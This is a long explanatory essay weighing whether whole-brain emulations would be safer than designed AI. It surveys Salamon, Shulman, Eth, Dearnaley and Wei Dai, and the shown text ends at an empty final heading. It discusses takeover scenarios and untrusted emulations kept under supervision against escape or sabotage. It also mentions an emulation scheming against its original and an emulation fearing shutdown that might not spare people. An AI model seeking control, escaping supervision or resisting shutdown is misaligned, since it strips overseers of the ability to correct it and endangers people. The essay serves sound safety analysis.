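# Whole-brain emulations as a risk: would copied and enhanced human minds be selfish, uncaring or harmful?

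## What a whole-brain emulation is and how it could do harm

A whole-brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. People also call it an upload, or an "em" for short. Neuroscientists take an interest in the idea because it would be the end point of their attempts to model the brain. Economists and philosophers take an interest because a person who runs on a computer could do things that no living person can. Nobody has built a human emulation, and scientists have not managed to emulate even a one-millimetre worm from its complete wiring diagram, as a doctoral student in the field notes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

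A person with ordinary abilities can do only so much damage, and courts and police limit it further. An emulation would have the same motives as a person but much greater abilities. Some people think these human motives would make it safer than a powerful AI built from scratch. Others think it would be just as dangerous, or more so.

### Scan, translate, run

The standard account of the method is the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which divides the work into three stages.

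The scan would probably destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice, most likely with an electron microscope. The workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres and the synapses, the contact points where one nerve cell signals to another.

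Translation turns the pictures into a model. Software corrects distortions, fills in missing data and traces each fibre through the stack of slices. It then identifies the type of each cell, finds the synapses and estimates quantities such as how strongly one cell affects the next. The result is a list of parts and, for each kind of part, a mathematical rule for calculating its next state from its present state and inputs.

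A computer runs the model by applying those rules over and over. The program also needs a simulated or robotic body and surroundings for that body. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) expected an emulation with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide, though he thought even crude fingers and eyes might be enough to make its life worth living.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage before these, which is to record the brain's activity while the subject is still alive. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how they behave, and recordings help to determine that. Researchers can also hold back some of the recordings and test whether the finished model predicts them.

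Whole-brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that there is a level of detail between the atom and the whole brain below which small events stop mattering. Computers have such a level, because one can reproduce what a chip computes by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its wires. In a turbulent fluid, however, nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level lies somewhere between a network of firing neurons and a model that also follows the chemistry inside each cell.

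Builders would not need to know how the brain produces thought. Hanson compares emulation to porting software, which means moving an old program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the program's language can do this without knowing what the program is for. Similarly, someone who knew how small brain units respond to one another could copy a whole brain without understanding its larger organisation. Sandberg and Bostrom hold a weaker version of this view, in which builders would need some understanding of function, if only to know which data to collect and whether the emulation works.

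A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks the porting idea is hopeless in practice. The commenter says that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game *Pong* at its proper speed by simulating the chip transistor by transistor, so one has to understand the logic of the program. The objection seems only half right. The transistor is a bad level for copying a chip, and scale separation implies that a better one exists. But choosing that level requires knowing what can safely be left out, which is already a kind of understanding. How much understanding an emulation would require is an open question that matters for safety. If Hanson is even roughly right, the first people to run an emulation could copy it and speed it up before they knew what in it made the person patient or spiteful.

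### Emulation and designed AI

Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish emulating a brain from simulating it. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its input. A rule f produces the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g turns the state into behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f when the states of the two systems are matched one to one. An emulation therefore produces the same behaviour as the original through the same internal process.

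No copy could match its original forever. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences between two almost identical brains would grow until the two behaved differently. A more reasonable standard is that the emulation should do only what the original might have done if the same chance events had happened to it.

A designed AI is one that engineers program or train rather than copy from a particular brain. Language models are designed AIs, however human they sound, because they learn to reproduce patterns in text that people have written. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An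 emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that it had none.

Not everyone draws the line there. *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong essay on the ethics of digital minds, also counts as an upload a model that engineers train on enough data about one person, provided that it behaves like that person with high fidelity. The difficulty is how anyone would establish the fidelity. A trained imitation is most reliable in situations like those in its training data, and a mind that runs at a hundred times human speed alongside a thousand copies of itself is in a situation that no diary covers. With a true emulation there is at least a reason to expect the person's dispositions to carry over, namely that the machinery behind them is the same. (It is a further question whether the actual person would behave well in such a position.)

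### Four powers

An emulation could be copied. A law firm with an emulation of one good contract lawyer could make a thousand copies of her within a week, all with her training and memories. The copies would begin to differ as soon as they were made, because each would have her own experiences.

An emulation could also run fast. Hanson calculates that one with a body 7 millimetres tall would move and think about 260 times faster than a human, so it would experience a year in roughly 34 hours.

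An emulation can also be saved and restored. Suppose an emulated soldier stores a copy of his brain state every morning. If an explosion destroys his body and the computer that runs him, his commanders can install that morning's copy in new hardware, and he loses less than a day of memories.

The last power is editing. An employer might give a copy the software equivalent of a stimulant, see whether it works longer hours, and if the result is bad, restart it from the same saved state with a different dose. Ordinary people take drugs too, but they can't be reset to try again. Hanson does not recommend such experiments, but he expects that someone would carry them out if they worked.

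The four powers strengthen one another. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that speed and copying together could turn even one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers. The powers also belong to whoever controls the hardware, which may not be the emulation. One of Hanson's worries is that pirates who stole a single copy of an emulation might put millions of copies into forced labour. So the same powers can make an emulation dangerous or make it a victim, and possibly both if someone else has edited it and put it to use.

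Designed AI has all four as well. That is why so much of the argument about which is safer comes down to motives.

### Having human desires and being aligned

An unfriendly AI is a designed AI that is powerful enough to override people and whose goals do not include their welfare, though it need not hate them. The standard example is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. To make more, it uses up everything people need.

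A mind is aligned if it reliably acts for the good of the people its actions affect. *3. Uploading* argues that having human values would not automatically make an emulation aligned, and calls it a dangerous mistake to assume otherwise. Its counterexample is Stalin, whose human desires did the citizens of Russia no good. Wanting what is good for other people is different from having human desires, and is rare enough in humans, according to the essay, to have its own name, "love".

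The essay then defines a well-aligned agent as one with no self-interested desires, closer to an angel than to a saint. Every emulation fails that standard, but so do kind, harmless people, so failing it is little evidence of how much harm a mind would do. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses "aligned" more loosely and describes an emulated human as "aligned or mostly-aligned" in a sense. It also matters whom an emulation is aligned with. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats a faster emulation of a person as proof that a cleverer mind can share the aims of a less clever one, but adds that the emulation might scheme against its original if the original overworked it. Even a loyal emulation would be loyal to only one person, so other people might have little reason to feel safe.

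### Four ways to do harm

If an emulation runs a city's electricity supply and the homes lose power one winter, at least four things could have gone wrong.

She may have been selfish. Power was short, she needed it to keep herself and her copies running, and she put herself first. She knew people would freeze and was sorry about it.

She may have been indifferent, wanting the power for some project and never considering the residents. Her speed might encourage this, because at 260 times human pace, a resident's one-minute complaint would seem to her to last more than four hours.

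Or the emulation may have changed. The engineer whose brain the city scanned would never have cut off a hospital, but after much editing, or centuries of experience, the emulation no longer shares her concerns. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises a milder doubt about whether human motives would survive in an alien digital environment.

In the remaining case nobody did anything wrong. Thousands of emulations each bid a little more for electricity to stay in business, and the price rose beyond what households could pay. Hanson describes a similar effect in the labour market. A contract lawyer agrees to be copied because the copy would find its life worth living, then agrees to another copy. Wages fall towards the lowest that any such lawyer will accept, and many others lose their work, although no one intended this.

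The precautions against the same blackout depend on its cause. Choosing a kind and honest person to scan would help against selfishness and probably against indifference. It would help much less if somebody had edited the emulation, and it might not prevent the bidding at all, because a kind emulation would also have to pay for electricity.

### Why consciousness can stay open

Whether an emulation would feel anything makes little difference to any of this. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several criteria for a successful emulation. It might behave recognisably as one individual and keep most of that individual's memories and skills, or do a job so well that acquaintances could not tell it from the original. Whether it has experiences and whether it is the same person are separate criteria. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could meet the behavioural criteria, and that this view requires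 no strong assumption about the metaphysics of mind.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with computing elements that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person would behave as before and still claim to be conscious, whether or not the claim was still true. Chalmers thinks it would be. He is unsure whether a person survives when the scan destroys the brain and only the emulation is left. Whatever the answers to these questions, an emulation of someone who steals from others would behave the same way.

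Consciousness matters a great deal for what people owe to emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, count the mistreatment of AI systems that merit moral consideration as a danger alongside that of unaligned systems. How people treat emulations also affects how the emulations behave, whether or not they are conscious. An emulation of someone who would resent slavery will act resentfully if enslaved.

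### Where the positions part

The case for emulations is that they might inherit human motives and that people have long experience of understanding human minds. 80,000 Hours gives both reasons but is not sure that speeding up the technology would be good. *3. Uploading* counters that people cannot be trusted with the powers enhanced emulations would have, and that only an aligned AI could keep such emulations in check. Hanson expects competition among copies to change wages and values drastically, but still thinks that total wealth would rise and that almost everyone could gain. A more pessimistic view is that this competition would erode whatever was human in the competitors. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be welcome but that the research is harmful, because half-finished results could help others build unfriendly AI first.

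These positions differ partly on what power does to people and whether people's values would last through long life and editing. They also differ on whether one emulation, or one group of copies, could get far enough ahead to seize control, and on what competition would do if nobody did. The objection to the research depends instead on how much of the brain engineers would have to understand before they could copy a whole one, and how much of that understanding they could put to other uses first.

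## The case that emulated people are safer than designed AI

People who would rather share the world with powerful emulations than with powerful designed AI usually begin with how many different goals a mind could have. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon argues that an intelligent agent rearranges the world to suit its goals, that a more intelligent agent can change more of it, and that most very large changes would kill people. Salamon adds that values already differ starkly among animals, and that the range of possible values is probably far wider. A powerful AI that left enough of the world alone for people to live in would therefore be rare, and Salamon compares designing one to threading a needle. An emulation would start with the values of somebody who already lives in the world and presumably wants most of it to stay.

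Salamon gave this talk, joint work with Carl Shulman, at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. MIRI (2014), the research institute where both had worked, later released the transcript. Salamon was not entirely confident even of the central claim. She said emulations would "maybe" care about keeping other people's atoms in place, and she showed a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the downside.

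In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Daniel Eth (2017) argues that engineers designing a safe AI would have to learn how to give it any chosen set of values and also specify human values in terms it could use. Eth doubts that anyone could explicitly define fairness or happiness. The builders of an emulation could skip both tasks, because the values come with the brain. An emulation could also tolerate small mistakes in its construction, since brains cope well with minor disturbances. Eth sees no reason to expect the same of a designed AI.

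This argument is weaker than it sounds if it treats a designed AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. Engineers aim for particular goals, and language models learn a great deal from human writing about what people want. A current model can explain quite well why a rigged lottery is unfair, which makes Eth's second job look easier than it did in 2017. But a system can understand fairness without being motivated to act fairly. An emulation of a fair-minded person should include whatever made her act fairly as well as her understanding, so if emulations have an advantage, it is in their motives.

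### Knowing what to expect

Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity, and a good part of her case rests on the preparation this allows. Her talk abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, suggests using existing psychology to choose whom to scan, and designing institutions in which each emulation does best for itself by following the rules. For example, a law might require two unrelated emulations to approve every new copy, much as some banks require two officers to open a vault. Legislators could debate such a law decades before anyone scans a brain, but they could do much less to prepare for a designed AI whose motives nobody can describe yet.

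Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. They could also use the original person's history, including how she treated people who could do nothing for her. But all of this evidence comes from people living at ordinary speed among rough equals, so it is a better guide to how an emulation would behave at first than to how it would behave over a thousand years.

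Inspectors would probably have to judge an emulation mostly by watching what it does, since looking inside it would not help much. Salamon describes the brain as "spaghetti code", meaning a program so tangled that nobody can follow it. But inspectors could reset the emulation between tests, for example to find out how large a bribe it would refuse. Salamon thinks an organisation could use such testing to fit emulations into very carefully defined roles. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and admits that the picture is dystopian.

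She also says moral objections might rule it out. Bradley and Saad argue that a mind which merits moral consideration would be extremely hard to make safe without mistreating it, and repeated testing is a good example. Few people would accept subjecting a human employee to the most informative tests. Engineers can run the same tests on a designed AI, probably with fewer qualms, so it isn't clear that emulations would be easier to inspect.

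### Less to gain from cutting corners

Developers in a race have a reason to neglect safety if a careless design can still do useful work. Some defenders of emulation think this temptation would be much smaller with emulations, because one that works at all would have motives close to those intended. A designed AI might write excellent software while its goals are badly wrong. But an emulation's skills and motives come from the same brain by the same process, so if the copy of a lawyer can draft contracts as well as she did, the brain processes that kept her honest probably work too. If they are right, reducing the risk might mainly require preparing institutions, with less need to control how developers work.

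The same defenders concede that an emulation could have something like brain damage. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that the first productive emulations might resemble amnesiacs with brain damage whom developers had gradually altered, often in novel ways, to improve their performance. A business or state that waited for more trustworthy emulations would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage, and the longer it needed to wait, the more likely somebody would be to deploy untrustworthy ones.

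Some patients with damage to the front of the brain keep most of their intelligence but lose much of their restraint, so damage can change a person's motives while leaving most of their skills intact. The claim that an emulation would reproduce both or neither therefore looks about right for a faithful copy, but wrong for the less accurate copies that would come just before it.

Shulman proposes having the untrusted emulations develop trustworthy ones. Humans would have to supervise them closely to prevent escape or sabotage, and waiting for the supervisors would slow the research. Shulman argues that it could still go much faster than with human researchers alone, which would shorten the dangerous wait for trustworthy emulations.

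The comparison with a designed AI that might turn out unfriendly then looks roughly like this:

| | Emulation of a known person | Designed AI that might be unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| Starting goals | Those of the person scanned, good or bad | Whatever the design and training produce, which may differ from what the engineers wanted |
| Predictability | Psychology and the person's own history give some guidance, less so after editing | Tests of the system and its predecessors give some guidance, but no lifetime among people |
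| Ease of inspection | Hard to read from the inside; repeated tests raise moral objections | Also hard to read if engineers trained it; repeated tests raise fewer objections, unless it too merits moral consideration |
| Incentive to cut corners | Low for a faithful copy, high for a damaged one that can already do paid work | High, because it can be useful before anyone knows its goals |

Emulations do best on starting goals. Their advantage on incentives depends on developers getting quickly from damaged copies to faithful ones.

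### Four years into four thousand

Salamon's best-known example draws on the nuclear arms race, in which the United States built a bomb about four years before any other country. Suppose the leader in a race towards AGI has a similar lead and reaches emulation first, with enough computing power already available (a hardware overhang) to run the emulations at a thousand times human speed. The leader's emulated researchers would then experience four thousand years before the rival caught up, and could use that time to design careful safety measures. At a hundred times human speed, they would have four hundred years.

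The lead has to be over every dangerous rival, including those who are not trying to emulate anyone. If a competitor is six months away from a designed AI, a four-year lead in brain scanning gives the emulations only six months, which would seem to them like five hundred years at full speed. That is a lot of time to think, but physical experiments would not speed up with them. A laboratory experiment that takes a day would seem to the emulations to take nearly three years, and so would a day-long run on a computer that had not sped up with them.

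Salamon counts the slow computers as an advantage. She cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Part of the idea is that faster computers let people build AI by brute force, without understanding it. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so the computers would never seem to them to get faster. They would have far more thinking time for each unit of computing, which would favour designs they understood in depth. They could also watch the AI programs they were testing more closely, since a program that outpaces a human supervisor might look slow to them.

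Eth also suggests using the speed of emulations to help align designed AI. Some alignment proposals have an AI learn values by observing people and receiving their feedback, and fast emulations could supply far more feedback in a year than ordinary people can. But the AI would learn the emulations' values, so this helps other people only if the emulations still share their concerns after all the time they have experienced.

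### Emulation as a passing stage

Salamon does not think a world of emulations would last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so the period would end in either AGI or a permanent halt to the research. She lists four stable outcomes: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself), and an uncontrolled one. The present situation is unstable too, so she judges emulation by whether passing through it makes the good outcomes more likely, and she thinks it probably does.

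Eth reports an objection to this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Designed AI will eventually be more powerful than emulations, because the brain's architecture does not limit it. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to designed AI. If designed AI comes first and goes well, the later transition to emulations holds little danger.

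Developing emulations before designed AI is safer only if emulations would reduce the risk from designed AI by enough to offset the risk of creating emulations. Let *a* be the risk of disaster in the move to emulations, *b* the risk when ordinary humans build designed AI, and *c* the risk when emulations build it. Emulation first is safer if (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1 − *b*. With invented figures of 10 per cent for *a* and 30 per cent for *b*, *c* would have to be below about 22 per cent, which means emulations would have to cut the risk from designed AI by more than a quarter.

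Eth thinks they would. He expects *a* to be small, because seven billion minds of human intelligence already existed when he wrote and none had taken over the world. But none of those minds could copy themselves, so this is less reassuring than he suggests. He also expects the brain's tangled structure to slow any self-improvement, giving people time to stop a dangerous emulation. On *c*, he argues that a team of fast and unusually ethical emulations might fail to build a safe AI, but would have a better chance than ordinary researchers. His main worry is that economic competition among emulations might lead firms to treat safeguards as optional.

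The view that emulations would be safer is fairly common among people who follow the subject. Salamon's abstract cites an informal poll at a 2009 Singularity Summit workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer path to AGI, though the attendees were not a neutral sample.

Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, partly because the same research would also speed up brain-like AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, names three conditions for the strategy: AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and the hurry does not create other risks. The effort was still modest, and the workshop's three development grants totaled $6,000. A year later, Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for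 Safe AI Workshop* (2024) gave shorter AGI timelines as a reason for some people's interest in speeding up neurotechnology. But shorter timelines also leave less time to build a safer alternative.

### Values as complex as the mind that holds them

A more radical position, which its proponent calls uploadism, is that emulation is a good way to align a powerful mind with a person, and close to the only way. It combines two claims, each with a weak and a strong version.

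Upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation would be aligned with its original. In the weak version, a typical emulation cares at least a little about the person it came from. Even if it gained control of everything, it would protect her and would not want anyone to take her apart for raw materials. In the strong version, near-perfect alignment is possible, to the point where the emulation acts entirely for the original's benefit. The proponent is confident of the weak version and thinks the strong one holds for some people but not others. People do not necessarily cooperate with copies of themselves, and torture could turn almost any copy against its original.

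The weak version of upload necessity is that it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a person unless the agent contains an emulation of her, whether or not its builders intended one. For example, an AI that learns what a woman wants by watching her doesn't need to know how she ties her shoes, but to predict what she would want in situations she has never met, it needs an increasingly detailed model of her, which eventually amounts to an emulation. The strong version is that a perfectly aligned successor is impossible without an emulation.

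Emulation may be necessary to capture a person's values, because they may be about as complex as her whole mind. If so, the only exact way to find out what she values in a new situation is to run her mind. Many values also refer to the person who holds them. A mathematician may want to spend the next ten thousand years solving problems himself, and an AI that published all the proofs tomorrow would spoil this for him. Even a strict utilitarian, whose principles might fit into a short formula, probably cares a bit more about her own family than about other people.

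Safety doesn't seem to need exact alignment, even if exact alignment may well need an emulation. People can live peacefully beside neighbours without having identical minds. An AI that understood people roughly and cared about them enough to leave them alive and free would satisfy most of those who worry about extinction. Critics also object that there may be correct ways to turn a person's confused wishes into consistent preferences. If so, a designed AI could apply them, while an emulation might lack the philosophical ability or the inclination to work them out. The proponent replies that the emulations would have plenty of time for philosophy once the danger from AGI had passed.

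Engineers would build these emulations without relying on a brain scan, by training a new network to predict one person's actions, with recordings of her brain activity to make the task easier. They would then supply older and older recordings, so that the network had to work out her decision instead of finding it in the data. Yudkowsky warns that a system able to predict a person in this way may have to be cleverer than she is, and could be a quite different mind playing her part. The proponent accepts the warning but thinks that enough brain data would make a faithful simulation the easiest way to predict her. Until somebody shows this, the result is a designed AI that imitates a person, and the argument from inherited values does not apply to it.

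### Emulations that police one another

The proponent of uploadism rejects the idea of a single set of "human values". To protect people other than the original, he would emulate a fairly large number of people, more than ten once the technology is proven and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turned out to be evil sociopaths, he expects the rest to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

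An older version of the idea compares two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe to be friendly, test it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, people upload a thousand of their best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If the scientists are wrong about their AI, there may be nothing that can stop it, whereas several hundred other uploads can step in if a few turn out to be dangerous. Ordinary voters would also find the danger from uploads easier to understand, since everyone has some idea of what a bad person with too much power might do.

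Emulating a larger group of people gives some protection, up to a point. Suppose that one candidate in twenty would do serious harm given the chance, and that nobody can tell which. If ten people are chosen at random, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous, but less than one chance in ten thousand that half of them are. Among a thousand people, about fifty would be dangerous. A larger group will therefore almost certainly include dangerous people, but the others will almost certainly outnumber them. This assumes that each person is chosen independently, so a company that uploaded a thousand of its own managers, or made a thousand copies of three people, would get much less protection.

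Mutual policing also requires the number of emulations to stay fixed. One emulation with enough hardware to run ten thousand copies of itself would outnumber the other 999 by ten to one. Shulman suggests in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that such copies might also coordinate unusually well, because they would be ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The emulations must therefore be able to enforce a limit on copying against the one who most wants to break it.

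Timing is a harder problem because, at a thousand times human speed, an emulation that starts one day before the others has nearly three years to itself, and one that starts a month early has more than eighty. Starting everyone together would avoid this, but somebody has to be the first test subject. Developers could run that first emulation at human speed on an isolated machine, if they were willing to give up the advantage of speed during the test. The first group would also have to let in the second. The proponent says that if he were in the first group, he would probably try to upload many people from his own intellectual community next. He means this kindly, but it shows how much the first group would decide for everyone else.

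Finally, the emulations must be roughly equal in speed and hardware, and must be able to find out what happens on one another's machines. Critics worry about private servers, where an owner could do anything to the emulations undetected, and the emulations could not rise up as a mistreated population sometimes can. Another worry is that a rival could abandon the human design and build minds that hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. The proponent hopes that reckless modifications will be regulated, or that early emulations will learn to improve themselves safely, but either would have to happen before the rival got far ahead.

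This plan is in some tension with Salamon's example of the four thousand years, which depends on one side having an enormous lead, because mutual policing works only if nobody has such a lead. The two could be compatible if a varied group of emulations shared the lead and its members stayed equal. The members could then police one another, but outsiders could not police them and would have to rely on what they chose to do with their lead.

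## The case that people cannot be trusted with an emulation's powers

Critics of emulation mostly accept that an emulation would keep the motives of the person scanned, but argue that human motives are safe only in people with human abilities. Roger Dearnaley makes the fullest version of this case in *3. Uploading*. He thinks emulations should have human rights, because they would resent slavery as much as anyone. He would give one vote to each person who once had a living body, shared among all that person's copies, so that the copies could not outvote everybody else. He worries about what emulations could do outside elections.

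### From human desires to a race

Dearnaley argues that having human desires does not make a person aligned. Besides Stalin, he cites autocrats in general, very few of whom have served their people well, and the existence of locks and police. He admits that autocrats may be a biased sample, and that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness. The exceptions he names are sociopaths, whom he puts at a few per cent of people without giving a source. This part of the argument is sound but doesn't establish much, because even kind and harmless people are not aligned in his strict sense.

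He next argues that law keeps people of ordinary ability civilised. The police can catch a burglar because he is about as clever as they are and they outnumber him. Dearnaley offers little evidence of how much the law achieves, and one fact he mentions counts against him: in most places the police solve very few of the crimes less serious than murder. If so, many people who could get away with stealing don't steal, and something besides the law must restrain them, such as conscience, habit or their neighbours' opinion. An emulation should inherit the conscience and the habits, though it might have few neighbours whose opinion mattered to it.

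Emulations would escape this rough equality. Besides copying themselves and running fast, they could exchange thoughts at high speed and perhaps merge copies that had been apart for a few hours or months. Dearnaley treats most of this as well known, which seems fair for copying and speed, since any program can have both on suitable hardware. Self-improvement is more doubtful. He expects minor upgrades to be possible and admits that larger ones may be very hard, but the most frightening part of his case depends on the larger ones. In his example, someone uploads early, raises her IQ to 1,000 and still loses everything to an emulation with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. These numbers mean very little, because IQ scores rank people against one another and no test could place anyone at 1,000. Dearnaley thinks even a very moral person with such powers might start managing everybody's life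 for their own good.

From there Dearnaley expects a race to self-improve, which one emulation would win and nearly everyone else would lose. The losers would include most of the other emulations, since torture and mind control would work better on people who live inside a computer. He mostly asserts this step. He asks how anyone could build a stable society out of rapidly self-enhancing people, and says he would like to know. That is a good question, but the lack of an answer doesn't show that one emulation would win.

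Dearnaley concludes that uploading without aligned AI is considerably more dangerous than AI without uploading, even though he thinks people with a conscience are less badly misaligned than the imaginary paperclip machine. His reason seems to be that engineers can at least try to build an AI with the morals of an angel. To give emulations the same morals, they would have to rebuild existing human characters, which he thinks is technically harder, and persuade every emulation to agree to it. He therefore reverses uploadism and calls aligned AI the only solution to the problem of uploading. He wants an aligned AI, at least twice as clever as the cleverest emulation, to enforce the law. It would forbid the more dangerous powers or attach conditions to them, such as the loss of mental privacy.

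The comparison of emulated people with designed AI is the least supported part of the case. It depends almost entirely on how hopeful one is about aligning such AI. For anyone who expects engineers to fail, the relevant comparison is with an unfriendly AI, and by Dearnaley's account most emulated people would have better motives than that. One reader of *3. Uploading* suggested that if humanity were stuck on alignment, researchers could experiment on, edit and monitor a single emulation in a laboratory, and would probably end up with something better aligned than an unfamiliar neural network. The reader called this dystopian and would accept it only if human survival were at stake.

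Dearnaley's opponents can also propose choosing whom to scan, and scanning several people so that they restrain one another. Both precautions help more if most people have a conscience, as Dearnaley says they do, but less if the people with the first working machines choose to scan themselves.

### Palaces, and the price of sparing people

Dearnaley raises, but doesn't believe, the objection that an emulated tyrant would be easy to satisfy because virtual palaces and servants would cost almost nothing, leaving no need to take anyone else's. He argues that dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, as well as real palaces for their relatives. They also don't retire once they have a nice house, partly because someone with so many enemies cannot safely give up power. He has wondered whether the United Nations should run a kind of witness protection scheme for dictators who would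 like to stop.

He is probably right about dictators, but most people want obedience less than dictators do, and caring about others a little is enough to leave them alive when that means giving up little. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an emulation with the rest of the solar system at its disposal could leave the planet alone and hardly notice the loss. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to give up even that much.

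But sparing people would become easy only later. Early emulations would run on Earth and need the same electricity as everyone else. An emulation that feared being switched off might also think it very risky to spare the people who could do it.

### Whether selfishness survives reflection

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on LessWrong, is not sure that a selfish person with thousands of years to think would become less selfish, as defenders of emulation sometimes hope. In *Where do selfish values come from?* he considers what selfish people would do with their values if they examined them carefully, and one of his examples involves copying.

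Suppose a selfish woman is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the two resulting people must choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the woman wants the chooser to give the other person two units, because either person will be a continuation of her. But after the split, the chooser feels only her own pleasure and takes the single unit. The woman can foresee this, so she has a selfish reason to change her values before she is copied.

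Dai sees at least two ways of doing this. She could freeze her values, so that they refer permanently to whoever she cares about now. Or she could decide that letting experience narrow her concern to one person was a mistake, and rewind her values to an earlier state. If she rewound them to before her first experience, she would no longer be selfish. Dai thinks an AI in this position would simply freeze its values, whereas people judge their own values by philosophical standards that nobody has managed to spell out. He does not know which option people would choose, or which they should.

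Freezing would be bad for outsiders. The woman in the example has a reason to make her copies care about one another, but that reason doesn't extend to caring about anyone else.

In an exchange with the proponent of uploadism below *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Dai calls uploading carefully selected people "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier" than his own plan. His plan is to pause AI until people understand how to make reliable progress in philosophy, and then build an AI adviser that is very good at it. He fears that power may corrupt the chosen people, and that careful reasoning may support selfish values, or at least tend to lead to them. If reasoning does lead there, choosing thoughtful candidates could make matters worse.

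There is little evidence either way. The proponent's example of people with unusually unselfish values is effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can for anyone anywhere. Many of them would say that arguments helped to persuade them. His objection to Dai's alternative is more practical. He doubts that a pause could last long enough for philosophers to finish, because it becomes harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper.

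### Good intentions, bad judgement

A person can also sincerely want to do good and be wrong about what is good. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes distant ancestors who were already free to worship as they wished but left to found communities that permitted no disagreement. Such people might do very well in a test of honesty and self-sacrifice. Dai suspects that only a small minority of people treat their moral beliefs as possibly mistaken. He thinks that for most people morality is largely a way of earning status within a group, which would explain why sincere beliefs differ so much between groups.

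Dai fears that somebody might do terrible things with the resources of whole stars, or might waste them on a future much poorer than it could have been. The proponent of uploadism takes the first danger seriously and hopes that good government can prevent it, but admits that countries with laws against animal cruelty also have factory farms. Waste bothers him much less. He would accept losing 10 or 20 per cent of what the future could hold, since his aim is to keep people alive and he doesn't believe in "correct" values. To avoid making an early misconception permanent, he would choose the first few batches of emulations for their philosophical ability. Dai replies that philosophical ability is strongly associated with atheism, so many people would see the candidates as unrepresentative and oppose the plan.

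The two men are partly arguing about different dangers. A group of emulations with some mistaken opinions is much better than an unfriendly AI if the danger is extinction, but the emulations' mistaken opinions matter a great deal if the danger is a bad future that lasts for millions of years.

Dai also doubts that even good values would give good answers in very unfamiliar situations. He compares them to machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. An image classifier that recognises thousands of animals may misidentify one after a change to the picture too slight for a person to notice. Dai sees no reason why human values should be more reliable, and thinks they may give almost random answers outside a small range of situations. His main concern is what AI might do to living people, for example by giving them power faster than their moral development can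 keep up with, but an emulation would face the same difficulty from its first day. If it ran a thousand times faster than a person, it would have more than an hour to think about each reply in a negotiation while the person had four seconds, and no moral tradition has had to decide whether bargaining on those terms is fair.

One answer is that people can reason explicitly, and so can notice when their intuitions are unreliable. They already cope tolerably well with conditions far from those in which humans evolved. Dai agrees that reasoning and intuition can check each other, and that feeling confused is a useful warning, but he argues that sometimes both fail together or one overrules the other, as in Nazism and cults. Another critic trusts instinct more than reflection. Someone may conclude from a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and what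 holds him back is the gut feeling that killing so many is wrong. An emulation ought to have such feelings too, unless somebody edits them out.

The worry about deliberate manipulation is harder to answer. Dai points out that an attacker can easily check whether the target has adopted the new values, but the target may be unable to tell manipulation from a useful argument. Saved copies would make this much worse. Someone who stole a copy of an emulated minister could try ten thousand speeches on it, resetting it after each, and give the minister only the one that worked.

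### Worse than extinction

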